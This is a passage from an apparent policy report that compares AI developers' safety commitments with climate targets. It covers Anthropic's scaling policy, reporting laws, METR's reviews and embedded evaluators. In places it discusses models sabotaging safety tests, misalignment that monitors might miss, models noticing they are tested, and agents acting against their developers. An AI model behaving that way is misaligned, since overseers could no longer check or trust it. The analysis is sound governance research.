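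Anthropic also thinks that public goals work as a "forcing function". Improving security or blocking jailbreaks takes people from many departments, with different managers and other work to do, and a date known across the company helps them agree on what comes first. Anthropic says its old policy did this well when it was building its current safeguards against weapons misuse. This supports public goals, but the old policy also implied that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards weren't ready, so the example can't show that a goal without that threat works equally well.

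In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gave up the part of its policy that mattered. The old safety levels were supposed to make the company take expensive precautions or admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic can release a model without finishing anything on the roadmap. Mowshowitz called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and said that so much flexibility requires a great deal of trust, though he found some good details in the roadmap.

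Williams and Freund were also negative at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it would break. They also thought concrete near-term goals made the company's plans easier to judge than the old references to higher safety levels, which it had never fully defined. But they objected that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own performance.

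The first eight months gave both sides some support. Anthropic has published its delays and at least one failure, as Williams and Freund hoped. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post from August 2026, Mowshowitz said he had been wrong to be sceptical of the Risk Reports, since Anthropic was revealing a lot that it didn't have to. But the public still depends on Anthropic's word for nearly every result in the table. If the company had said in October that its testing of safety arguments was as thorough as planned, few outsiders could have contradicted it.

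The critics' proposals would partly solve this problem. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for its safety goals. Outsiders could check that figure, but OpenAI's 20% pledge shows that they would also need a published starting amount and regular reports. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to identify any commitments that it can't change without a slower, clearly defined procedure. If Anthropic had been barred from changing a goal in the two months before its target date, or from retiring one afterwards without recording a result, then in May the security project would have counted as late, and in October the alignment goal would have counted as partly missed.

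Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish dated goals of their own. Williams and Freund share that hope, but they worry that competitors will copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reporting. Companies have continued to make other kinds of voluntary promises. In September 2026, six of them signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

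## Can AI safety goals be measured and dated like emissions cuts?

AI developers have no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide to count, so their interim targets have to work differently from those of Frostwick, the refrigerator maker.

### What a tonne makes possible

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a company can count emissions from its boilers and vans in one set of accounts. Direct emissions add up across companies, so people can compare them with the global carbon budget and the pathways that modellers derive from it. In its *Foundations for Net-Zero Executive Summary* (2020), the SBTi described its work as translating climate science into targets that outsiders can assess, which it could hardly do without a unit, a budget and a pathway.

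Science doesn't settle how much each company should do. *Science-based targets miss the mark* (Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues, 2024) argues that generic targets presented as science-based have helped to justify too little effort by the richest countries and companies. *Corporate Climate Targets* (Peer, 2025) asks whether SBTi targets are as scientific as companies advertise. But people who disagree about Frostwick's fair share can still agree on how many tonnes it emitted.

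Unlike emissions, catastrophic risk from AI has no common unit. It covers dangers as different as a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, a spy who steals model weights, and a model that sabotages its developer's safety tests. People could in principle express all of these as the probability of a given number of deaths, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probabilities.

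Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest thing to count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as only "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves a rough guide to the harm it might cause. For example, two developers could use the same amount of compute to train equally capable models but create different risks if one keeps its model behind strong filters and the other lets anyone download the weights.

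Progress on AI safety is also hard to add up across companies. If Frostwick emits 1,000 tonnes less than planned and a rival emits 1,000 tonnes more, the climate is no worse off. But suppose ten developers have models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Nine have filters that stop almost every attempt, and the tenth has none. An attacker will use the tenth model, so it makes no difference if one of the other nine developers doubles the strength of its filters.

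Some AI risks would roughly add up. If each of ten developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 9.6%. A developer that halved its own risk would lower the total to about 9.1%. Governments could set a risk budget, perhaps tolerating a total of 1% and allowing each developer 0.1%. But nobody can currently measure whether a developer's risk is 1% or 0.1%, so governments couldn't enforce the budget.

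Setting a pathway for AI safety is harder still. Frostwick knows its starting emissions and has to cut them to near zero, but the safeguards an AI developer needs depend on what its future models can do. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will matter or which safeguards will be enough.

Meeting half of a safety goal may not bring half the benefit, either. If Frostwick makes half of its planned cuts, it prevents roughly half of the emissions. But an interim target of fixing half of a company's security weaknesses could look like good progress and protect very little, because an attacker can use any weakness that remains. Anthropic similarly says that its own security depends on "the strength of the weakest link".

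### A date can come too late

The broad security goal on Anthropic's roadmap is due on 1 July 2027, although the company thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". If a model reached that level on 1 February, the July deadline wouldn't move earlier. Anthropic could have a model capable of accelerating weapons development for five months before finishing the security work, and still meet its goal on time. The company hopes to meet its goals on time or early, and it already has other protections in place.

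If Frostwick replaces a boiler five months late, it emits five more months of carbon dioxide from that boiler, so the harm is proportional to the delay. But a thief needs to steal a dangerous AI model only once, so most of the harm could come from a short gap in protection.

### A trigger can be hard to recognise

An if-then commitment avoids the timing problem by tying the safeguard to the capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once such a model exists, its developer must keep the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, and release the model only in ways that reliably stop users from getting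 that advice. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even store it.

Researchers can't find out for certain whether a model has reached the trigger, because they would have to give amateurs the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. They could instead have volunteers practise similar steps with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Or they could have a human expert play the part of the model over chat, note where the volunteers needed help, and turn those exchanges into quick tests for real models.

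In 2024, most developers used simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These are better at ruling out the danger than at confirming it, because a model that does badly probably can't guide someone through making a weapon, while one that does well may or may not be able to. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once test results suggest that a model is getting close to the capability.

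Anthropic tried this approach for more than two years and found capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for certainty. An unclear trigger can therefore still work if the company treats doubt as a reason to act.

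### A trigger can also be rewritten

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was harder to apply. Under its policy at the time, a model would reach the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

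Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, as Williams and Freund explain. The old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy recommends that companies across the industry make a similar case at the higher threshold, but Anthropic no longer promises to make one itself. It had, however, already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models.

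One way to reach the higher threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. Because growth compounds, models that normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure would then improve 81-fold.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that a steady overall pace doesn't count, even if AI tools are the only reason it is steady. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the pace, but the model wouldn't have crossed the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, and it reasons that a steady pace may just stay steady. The distinction is sensible, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but the company is still interpreting a trigger that it has to obey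 itself.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of his post objects that a company hasn't really committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the commitment at any time.

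The same objection applies to dates, and Anthropic has moved one too, but a changed date is much easier to notice. Anyone can see that September is later than May, whereas it takes some expertise to tell whether a new definition of research automation is easier or harder to meet than the old one.

### Whichever comes first

A developer could combine a date with a capability threshold by promising to finish its security work by 1 July 2027 or before it has a model that can automate the work of a top research team, whichever comes first. If the model is going to be ready in February 2027, the security work has to be finished before then. If the model doesn't arrive until 2029, the work is still due by 1 July 2027, and the company can't postpone it by disputing whether its models have crossed the threshold.

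Anthropic has already used this kind of rule to schedule its tests. Its October 2024 policy required it to reassess its models after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and more efficient methods, or six months of improvements made after the main training. Both conditions were easier to check than whether a model had become dangerous.

A company can't time its security work to finish before a model reaches the danger level if it learns only afterwards that the model has reached it. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to deal with this by setting a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the danger level, but it dropped the figure in 2024 because its methods couldn't support such precise predictions.

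A better rule might set the deadline at the point when the developer can no longer make a strong case that its model lacks the capability. Uncertainty would then bring the deadline forward instead of pushing it back. The company would sometimes do expensive work years before it was necessary, and it would still need to say what it would do if it missed the deadline. If it would carry on anyway, the combined deadline would be clearer than a plain date but no more binding.

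### What a developer could count in the meantime

Even without a unit for measuring risk, AI developers can set interim targets for things they can count, but they can often improve those numbers without making anyone safer.

**Spending or computing power** is the most obvious thing to measure. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, and OpenAI once promised a share of its computing power. These figures measure how much a company puts in, and an auditor could check them. But suppose a developer with 60 of its 1,000 employees working on safety promises to raise that number to 100. It could meet the target immediately by moving 40 people who filter spam into the safety department.

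Anthropic's first policy called for using 1% of compute to get the best possible performance out of a model during tests. In October 2024, the company replaced this rule with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker might make. The new wording is closer to the aim, since 1% could be far too much or far too little, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

**A security level** is a better measure of results. RAND, an American research organisation, has a numbered scale of protection against increasingly capable thieves, and Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the industry once models pass certain thresholds. The scale is a little like the SBTi's standard, because an outside body wrote it and companies can compare themselves against it. But its steps aren't equal. RAND considers level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers,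 "currently not possible", so a company at level 4 might be far less than four-fifths of the way there.

A company can also reach a level by narrowing what the level covers. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the safeguards' security standard. It argued that the main danger at that stage came from large numbers of users getting past the model's filters, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right, but a reader who saw only that Anthropic had met the standard wouldn't know about the exclusion.

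Even a real improvement can address the wrong weakness. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have led it to underinvest in ordinary security. Protecting the weights also doesn't ensure that the model will refuse to help a customer who asks for something dangerous.

**The share of models tested before internal use** would address a gap, because a company's own staff often use a model before the public does. A developer that uses 20 models internally and tests 19 of them first can report 95%, but that figure means little if the untested model is the most powerful. A score of 100% could also mislead, because it doesn't show how good the tests were. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts, but the models would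 still have counted as tested.

Nobody seems to have proposed a target for this share. Nine of the twelve safety frameworks that METR reviewed cover when or how often the company will test its models, so some developers could probably calculate this share already.

**The time taken to report an incident** has a clear unit, and a company could lower its limit from 30 days to 10 and then to 3. But the company would also look better if it monitored its systems less and found fewer incidents, or took longer to decide that something was an incident.

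Anthropic has a similar deadline for some models that it uses only internally. It has 30 days to publish a risk analysis after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If staff began using the model on 1 March and Anthropic made that determination on 1 May, it could publish on time on 31 May, three months after staff began using the model. A deadline that ran from the first internal use would be harder to postpone.

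**Publishing a plan** is the easiest of these to verify, and the signatories at Seoul have already accepted a deadline for it, but companies can publish very different things. METR notes that the frameworks from Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular areas instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere's covers malware and discriminatory outcomes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of its signatories. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a company can't list only thresholds it has already dealt with.

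Any of these targets would be more useful alongside a direct test of the safeguards. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper suggests having a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, try to break the safeguards, and accepting them only if the team fails. A developer could turn this into an interim target by promising that by one date, skilled attackers would need at least 100 hours to get past its filters, and by a later date, at least 500. The developer could still cheat by hiring poor attackers, but if the attackers were good, an increase in hours would mean that misuse had become harder.

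### What others have taken from climate policy

Several writers have compared climate policy with AI governance, and most of them want something stronger than voluntary pledges.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for computing power. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and sell permits to use it. A developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. For a run that used 100 units of compute, for example, a careful developer might need 80 permits and a careless one 150.

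Regulators could check a cap on computing power because data centres already meter and bill for its use. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their training runs to avoid the rules. A more basic problem is that adjusting permits for safety requires the same judgement about risk that counting compute was supposed to avoid, since someone has to decide that one developer deserves 80 permits and another 150. The cap could still slow the growth of the largest models, but only the adjustment would reward developers for making a given model safer.

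*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes tradable allowances, but for the computing power that companies use to run models for consumers, not to train them. The allowances are meant to make AI more efficient. They would do little about catastrophic misuse, since a person might need only a few conversations with a model to get dangerous advice.

Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team at Arcadia Impact's AI Safety Governance Taskforce, prefers capability thresholds. She argues that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, worked because scientists gave governments specific things to measure. She would make some capability benchmarks legally binding and require models to pass them before release, though she admits that such benchmarks are hard to set because AI changes so fast. She also wants any international agreement to make leaving costly, as the Montreal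 Protocol did by restricting trade with countries outside it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also attributes the treaty's success to scientists agreeing on the danger, companies having alternative chemicals, and poorer countries receiving financial help. AI developers don't yet have an obvious substitute for powerful models, which weakens the comparison.

A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, points out that many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. The essay suggests that AI may not have an exact point where it becomes dangerous either. Karnofsky similarly concluded at Anthropic that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Both arguments favour several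 graded thresholds over a single one.

Other writers draw lessons about speed. Perlo (2025) notes in *After Paris* that governments held 21 annual climate conferences before they signed the Paris Agreement, and its central emissions targets weren't binding. He wants countries to start negotiating binding AI agreements before scientists agree on the risks. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in the magazine Resources, calls AI "climate change on steroids" because some experts expect catastrophic risks within years, and favours legislation over leaving decisions to executives. The speed of AI development is a reason to avoid long voluntary timetables, but it also makes a law's technical details more likely to be out of date when the law takes effect.

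The world has billions of emitters but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a regulator could examine each developer closely. That regulator might need a common unit less than the SBTi does with its 11,000 companies.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI version of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), with an outside body approving each developer's dated targets against a common standard. The closest things to added milestones are Williams and Freund's minimum for staff or spending and Wang and colleagues' proposed progress report six months after a pledge. Wang and colleagues also want each pledge to state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. An approving body would need that information before it could approve a target.

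Anthropic suggests that, until governments regulate, independent standard-setters and auditors could review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary schemes. It also warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. A reviewing body would have to settle those disagreements itself, whereas the SBTi could start from accounting rules that companies already used.

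## Who could check AI safety goals and require regular reports?

No organisation approves AI developers' safety goals in advance the way the SBTi approves emissions targets. But several laws and voluntary schemes now provide for developers to report on their safety work, and outsiders have started to examine some of those reports.

### What developers have to report

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report, and how often | Penalty |
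|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework, reviewed every year; a report with each new model; a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly the same companies | Much the same, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
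| Safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that choose to sign | A safety framework, assessed every year; a report on each model, updated at least every six months for the most capable ones | None in the code itself, but the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| OECD reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct | Any organisation that volunteers | Answers to a public questionnaire, with yearly updates encouraged | None |
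| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | A public assessment of catastrophic risk every three to six months | None |

The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which would barely affect a developer with $10 billion in revenue (0.01% of that revenue). Under the AI Act, the same company could owe $300 million.

The public also sees less than the table suggests. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of internal risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from public records requests. Signatories of the European code send their full reports to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where these would help assess or reduce the risks.

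Climate rules are more specific. The SBTi's new standard, for example, would require Frostwick, the refrigerator maker, to report on each target every year. SB 53 doesn't require such reports on safety goals. A developer must publish and justify any important change to its framework within 30 days, and it must follow its published framework. But if it keeps its dated goals in a separate document, it can abandon them without breaking that rule.

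The law even gives companies a reason to keep their goals out of the framework, since a goal inside it could expose them to a fine. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic's separate document for complying with SB 53 is weaker than the company's main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the arrangement was necessary for flexibility. The RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely and will probably create the same incentive.

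The European code is closer to the approach used for climate pledges. In its yearly assessment, a signatory must list the times it failed to follow its own framework and explain why. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have already reached. An official could compare this year's estimate with last year's and ask what the company had done to prepare, but everyone else would have to rely on the official to do so.

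The OECD's questionnaire covers an organisation's practices, such as how it identifies risks and secures its systems. A patient reader could compare a company's answers from two different years, but a company can complete the questionnaire without having set any goals.

Only Anthropic's Risk Reports must include missed goals in what they make public, and this requirement comes only from the company's own policy. The reports have also included other bad news. In its 14 August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It also disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

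Few companies would volunteer that they had such a gap. But the report came out four months after the gap was closed, and Anthropic could change its policy on Risk Reports at any time. A law would more easily prevent such a change than make companies disclose gaps sooner.

### What METR could see, and what it concluded

A disclosure rule can make a company publish its view of the risk, but someone else has to judge whether that view is right. The most detailed public attempt to do this comes from METR, the non-profit research group that counted the industry's safety frameworks. In October 2026, METR published its assessment of the part of the August Risk Report that covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

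Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of its text. It removed nothing, and METR says that its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks.

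Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that a model with severe, undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model exists.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that such a model exists and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop it. The chance that such a model exists and the safeguards wouldn't stop it is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. A reviewer who read the same evidence but thought the company's tests could easily miss a misaligned model might replace the 2% with 10%. The answer would then rise to 4%, with no arithmetic mistake in either estimate.

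METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. This is a bit like an inspector finding that Frostwick's emissions are low because the factory is working half shifts. That finding would stop being true if the factory got busier, and METR's could too, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

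The reviewers also called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. This is a serious criticism, because it means Anthropic might have written much the same report about a more dangerous model. Anthropic itself lists some related limitations of its analysis, including that it may underestimate how often its models realise they are being tested.

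The public version of the Risk Report left out some examples that the reviewers saw. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all 186 public pages carefully would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have known this without METR.

Outside review has also changed what Anthropic writes. METR examined a different section of the previous Risk Report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted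 for these plans, with an appendix on the differences.

### A claim about risk is different from a target

The SBTi decides whether the cut Frostwick promised for 2030 is large enough. In its October review, METR instead decided whether the evidence supported a statement about the models Anthropic had in July. It could have found that statement completely convincing and still had no opinion on whether the goals for 2027 were ambitious enough.

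Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal of automating investigations of attacks by 1 January 2027. A risk reviewer might ask whether Anthropic's slow investigations make its current models more dangerous, while a target validator would have to ask whether January is soon enough and whether a careful developer would also have promised something harder. The validator would have no published standard for judging this goal or the rest of the roadmap.

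METR has stated similar limits on its other work. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. It said it did not intend the testing to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Judging risk can still help with if-then commitments. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. A well-informed outsider can therefore publicly dispute a company's judgment about whether its own trigger has been met, even if the company doesn't have to accept the correction.

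### Who else could do the checking

| Checker | What it can see | Expertise | Who pays | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | What a developer agrees to share, plus classified intelligence | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks | Taxpayers | A change of government or policy |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on procedures, less tested on AI risk | The developer | The hope of further business |
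| Non-profit evaluator | Models and selected documents | Strong on testing AI models | Mostly donors | Reliance on developers for access |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal tools and discussions | Depends on who sends the staff | Donors, developers or government | Daily contact with the people it checks |
| Public scorecard | Only what is already public | Varies | Mostly donors or universities | Few ties to developers, but little to check claims against |

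The scorecards show how much access matters, since Wang and colleagues couldn't give companies credit for security measures the companies kept private. Scorecards work well for detecting that a company hasn't published a framework or that a goal has disappeared from a web page, and these checks take little enough work that somebody could do them every month.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, can discuss bioweapons and cyberattacks with intelligence agencies, which a university team usually can't. However, it tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access to them.

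Relying on fees from the companies it checks would be a bigger problem for an AI safety checker than for the SBTi, which gets little of its climate income from any single company. If the twelve developers with safety frameworks split the fees equally, each would provide about 8% of the checker's fee income. Losing one developer after a harsh verdict would hurt its budget, and losing three would force it to cut staff. Requiring developers to pay a levy whatever the verdict would mostly solve this.

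METR does some of its work without payment from the companies, and describes its agreement for the Opus 5.5 evaluation as unpaid. Working unpaid doesn't remove all the pressure on METR. Anthropic had the chance to edit the evaluation's summary, though METR approved the final text.

A checker could also compare companies with each other, as the SBTi does. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examined the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes, and used the same four-week window for each company. METR (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over checks on a single model at release. This makes sense when companies use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. It also fits regular reporting better,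 since a company can publish on a schedule even in a quarter when it releases no models.

### Six people at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the newest option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic that September to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their job would include verifying that the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

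The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

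Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests of AI models can go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic chose them and decides who meets them. Accenture, for example, has a partnership with Anthropic to help other companies use Claude. Accenture is too big to depend on that income, but an accountant with a similar partnership might not be allowed to audit its partner.

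*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR were bound by accountants' rules on conflicts of interest, it would probably have to withdraw.

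Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. Anthropic could end METR's access, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor over an unwelcome report. Six people also can't follow everything at a company of thousands.

The complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to judge. METR published serious criticisms of Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November 2026, which suggests it is willing to challenge the company. But in the last two reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its independence will be better tested when it thinks the risk is high and Anthropic wants to release a model anyway. Until then, METR's record gives more reason to trust its descriptions of the evidence than to rely on it to stop a release.

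Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need the right expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, a point EconoTimes also reports. If another group replaced METR as Anthropic's evaluator, readers would need to know whether a change in the verdict came from the models or from the new group's methods.

### What a checker can't publish

An AI developer that published every way of getting past its monitoring would help spies do so, and possibly its own models if the list ended up in their training data. Frostwick creates no comparable security risk by publishing that it emitted 100,000 tonnes.

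Companies can still make some safety information public. A company could report that its monitors caught 80% of simulated sabotage attempts, and keep the details of the missed attempts private. Readers could use the percentage to track progress from year to year, if someone trustworthy confirmed that the simulated attempts hadn't become easier to catch.

The same approach would work for the roadmap goal of completing a "strong majority" of a partly redacted list of security improvements. An embedded evaluator could read the full list in advance, record the number of items, and report in July 2027 that Anthropic had finished, say, 18 of 22. Outsiders would learn whether Anthropic considered 18 a strong majority, and whether the list had shrunk since the company set the goal, without learning what the items were.

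Commercial secrets are a harder problem. METR's embedded team had extensive private data when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

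That worry is legitimate, particularly for a company that wants the whole field to slow down. But a company could also cite it to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell which it is doing.

As a partial remedy, METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader of the October review could at least assume that Anthropic had cut nothing from METR's text. In November the evaluators knew much more but could disclose less of it, and this trade-off will probably get worse as access improves.

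SB 53 deals with part of the problem. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the developer gave the real reason for a redaction, but would first need grounds to investigate.

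### Amodei's plan for compulsory checks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for American legislation that would turn several of these voluntary arrangements into law. He had already argued for mandatory third-party testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the new outline.

Companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Sensitive details would go to regulators or independent evaluators. Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by them, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Every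 frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

Of the remaining two principles, one would limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and the other would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

The most useful proposal for checking goals may be a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has already adopted 14. Days are easy to count, so a developer could promise 14 days now, 30 by one date and 60 by another, much as Frostwick does with tonnes. The company could still evade the wait, for instance by declaring a model finished while continuing to adjust it, or by letting a slightly earlier version do the research. An embedded evaluator with access to the computer logs could catch this, but a member of the public couldn't.

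Amodei's main argument for a law is that voluntary checks don't cover companies that refuse them. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote, because one careless company could endanger everyone.

### Is it regulatory capture?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. That December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry, or one company in it, gets the rules written to suit itself.

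The worry is reasonable in general. Anthropic already writes long risk assessments and hosts evaluators, so it would find the new duties easier than a rival starting from nothing. If the tests cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, and one with $500 million would spend 10%. Anthropic has also helped shape the evaluators' methods by working with them first, and a licensing scheme might make those methods official.

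Critics also have a more specific reason for suspicion, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz judged that it would override so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Calvin complained that it also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

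But a company trying to capture its regulator probably wouldn't ask for the power in the November plan, which would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. The plan also covers frontier companies, so a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would have little to fear from it. The "regulatory capture" label is better read as a warning about who writes the details, especially the licensing rules for testers and the relationship with state laws. It doesn't settle whether outside testing is a good idea.

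Congress may not work out the details soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. They would need Republican votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that some Republicans might cooperate.

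### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

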